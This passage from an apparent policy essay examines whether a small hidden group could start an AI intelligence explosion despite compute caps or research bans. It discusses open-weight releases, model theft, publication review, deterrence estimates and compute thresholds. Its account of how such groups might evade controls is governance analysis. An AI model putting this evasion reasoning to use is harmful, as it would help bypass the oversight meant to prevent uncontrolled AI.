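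Better data may be harder for the group to obtain. Epoch AI thinks data explains much of the measured progress and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A group with $5 million could copy published methods but still lack the data that makes them work so well, unless a capable model could generate it.

### Starting from a public model

A group doesn't have to train its own model if somebody has already published a good enough one. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheaper open models have matched expensive closed ones after a short delay, often under a year. It relies on work from 2024 and 2025 for this, so the delay may have changed since.

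A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it, withdraw it, or close the accounts of customers who misuse it. Once the company releases the model for download, complete copies sit on private disks in many countries, and the company cannot delete them or monitor their use. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) therefore calls the spread of released models irreversible.

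The models may also become more capable after their release. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single improvement made after the main training usually helps a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. A model that looked safe to publish could become a useful AI researcher two years later if somebody finds a better way to use it.

A restriction can't undo the release of a model that is already public. If governments act before anyone publishes a model that can do AI research on its own, a hidden group still has to build or steal one. Once such a model has been published, the group needs only chips and ideas. Barnett and Scher also expect open releases of highly capable models to greatly increase the danger from malicious groups, for example by helping them design biological weapons.

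Theft would have the same effect as a release for whoever obtained the copy. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-equipped state. Most private groups are much less capable than states, though they might benefit if a state's stolen copy leaked. Groups could also pool their chips to train one model together over the internet, but slow connections make this inefficient, and every extra participant could expose the project.

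### Should governments restrict publication?

In an unrestricted race, a small group is unlikely to trigger an explosion first. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better methods. An access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, while a performance effect lets the biggest spenders achieve more with the same money. The biggest spenders therefore usually discover dangerous abilities first, which gives everyone else some warning. A cap on large training runs removes much of that protection, because it stops the leaders from advancing while the access effect continues to help smaller groups catch up.

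This possibility is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares hardware and algorithms to two horses pulling the same cart off a cliff. It cites the 2017 Transformer paper as proof that one publication can change what everyone can build. Publishing an improvement, instead of keeping it within one group, immediately reduces the compute that every group needs.

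Tadepalli's model gives another reason to slow work on efficiency. In the model, software alone can cause an explosion only if AI systems both take over more kinds of research task and do each task with less compute. The second condition is barely met: Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, and the threshold is 1. Lowering that return by about 6% would prevent the explosion in the model, however fast AI learned new tasks. But the 95% interval for the return runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the reduction needed could be anywhere from zero to more than half.

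Scher lists American precedents for controlling publication. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, whoever produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block patents that could harm national security. Scher suggests that before publishing, AI researchers in high-risk fields submit their results for review, perhaps by an automated system that could respond quickly.

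Restricting this research would seriously harm science. Biologists and hospitals use the same AI methods as the leading companies, whereas few people outside the weapons laboratories need to know how to build a warhead. A ban on efficiency research would hurt universities and poor countries more than rich companies, because cheaper methods help most where money is shortest. Computer scientists often post their code while they are still working on it, and reviewers would have to stop that in the restricted fields. Safety researchers would lose some of the outside criticism that finds their mistakes.

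Secrecy could make enforcement harder too. The International Atomic Energy Agency reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher proposes that inspectors read AI papers in the same way. Researchers who are forbidden to publish leave fewer such clues. Many important AI methods are also short enough for one person to remember and explain to another.

It seems more defensible for governments to require review only for methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI. Reviewers would miss some dangerous papers because nobody can reliably predict which idea will matter. But they could still make the threefold yearly gain in efficiency much slower without catching every one.

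### How many people would stop?

Scher guesses that a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the research effort. The reasoning is sensible, since most people obey laws and investors would leave a field that could send them to prison. But no survey, experiment or comparison with another banned science supports the numbers, and Scher says they are speculative and depend on whether people believe the law will be enforced. *Why a research ban?* more optimistically claims that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, but it also offers no evidence for that figure.

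If 30,000 people can advance frontier AI, these guesses range from 30 people, at 0.1%, to the work of 300 to 3,000, at 1% to 10%. The next table uses the growth model with a = 0.75 to show how long the hidden group would then need to match today's best model. It ignores the rising difficulty of new ideas, which would make all of these times longer.

| Efficiency gain before the ban | Research effort falls to 10% | Research effort falls to 1% |
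|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 24 years | 133 years |
| 6-fold a year | 14 years | 81 years |
| 16-fold a year | 9 years | 53 years |

The assumed 1.3-fold gain fits the less optimistic end of Scher's range. For progress to slow to that rate, research effort would have to fall to about 8% of its earlier level if the earlier rate was sixfold, or to 4% if it was 16-fold. So even a law that failed to stop one researcher in ten could delay a small group for a decade or more.

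Those who continued would disproportionately be the people least worried about the danger or most determined to ignore it, and He Jiankui showed that one such scientist can be enough. According to *Why a research ban?*, some people in the AI industry already say that humanity should give way to AI. Such people might build an underground network to share results. The paper argues that the police should pursue such a network as seriously as they would pursue someone enriching uranium in a garage.

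Deterrence also works only on people, so the threat of prison wouldn't reduce the number of copies a hidden group could run if it already had a model that can do research. Suppose that 160 chips running such a model can generate 1,000 tokens a second in total. By Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for a day-long research task, that would be enough to run about 170 automated researchers, though it would leave no chips for their experiments. Both tables assume that people still do most of the work, so they would greatly understate the risk if the ban came after full automation.

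### Is today's frontier enough for a trigger?

Matching today's best model would not by itself set off an explosion. Anthropic has better models than the public can use, thousands of times more chips than this group, and skilled staff, but has only roughly doubled its pace. If triggering an explosion takes the equivalent of 100 times the training compute of today's best model, the hidden group would need a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. That would take 8.4 years if efficiency tripled every year, 3.3 years if it grew 16-fold a year, and 35 years if it grew 1.3-fold a year.

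Going beyond the frontier also takes different work from catching up with it. Some of the fastest measured progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. But distillation can't take the group past the best model it can copy. To go further, the group would have to make its own discoveries, which requires experiments. At OpenAI, the final training runs took only about a tenth of the money spent on research compute, so a group that could just afford the final run would have no money left for the experiments.

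Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute matters in the long run. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on small budgets will approach the best ones, because each further increase in compute helps less. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of those researchers, now think this depends on how performance is measured. Scores with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers in a test, must eventually converge, but measures without one, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete, may never converge.

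Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under the usual scaling laws, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute would therefore make roughly twice as many mistakes. If the better model gets each step of a task wrong 1% of the time and the weaker one 2%, they perform almost equally well on a single step. On a task with 100 steps and no chance to correct mistakes, the better model succeeds 37% of the time and the weaker one 13%. AI research involves long projects, so the weaker model would be at a serious disadvantage. It could still eventually reach a fixed danger level, even if it never caught up with the leader.

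Besides satisfying their curiosity, most researchers need a salary and colleagues who can find their errors, and many want the recognition that comes from publishing. A secret group can offer little of this, and each recruit may later regret joining. If each member had a 5% chance of informing the police in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64% in a group of 20 and 14% in a group of three. The 5% figure is invented, and close friends might be far more loyal than that.

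A restriction has to hold these groups back only until the window of vulnerability closes. If that took ten years and methods became 1.3 times as efficient each year, they would end up about 14 times as efficient, so a compute limit set 14 times below the initial danger level would barely be low enough. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to be 59,000 times below that level, and no practical hardware limit could be that low. Regulators could also lower the limit as methods improved, but it would eventually cover computers that ordinary people own.

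### If a trigger needs little compute

All of this changes if Byrnes is right that someone could build a far more efficient kind of AI with little hardware. The group would already own enough chips, so it would not have to wait for the limit to erode. It would only need to discover how to build such an AI, which could happen next month or never.

A research ban would then work by reducing the number of groups searching. Suppose that 1,000 groups are searching and each has a 0.1% chance of success every year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 63%. If a ban leaves 100 groups, that chance falls to about 10% a year, but it reaches 63% over ten years. If only ten groups remain, the chance over ten years is about 10%. The ban would therefore probably fail within a decade at the high end of Scher's range for the remaining effort, and probably hold at the low end.

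Publication would matter even more in this case. A harmless-looking paper could contain most of the missing idea, and its readers could try the rest without special hardware. *Why a research ban?* admits that if people could train powerful AI on widely available consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and fail sooner.
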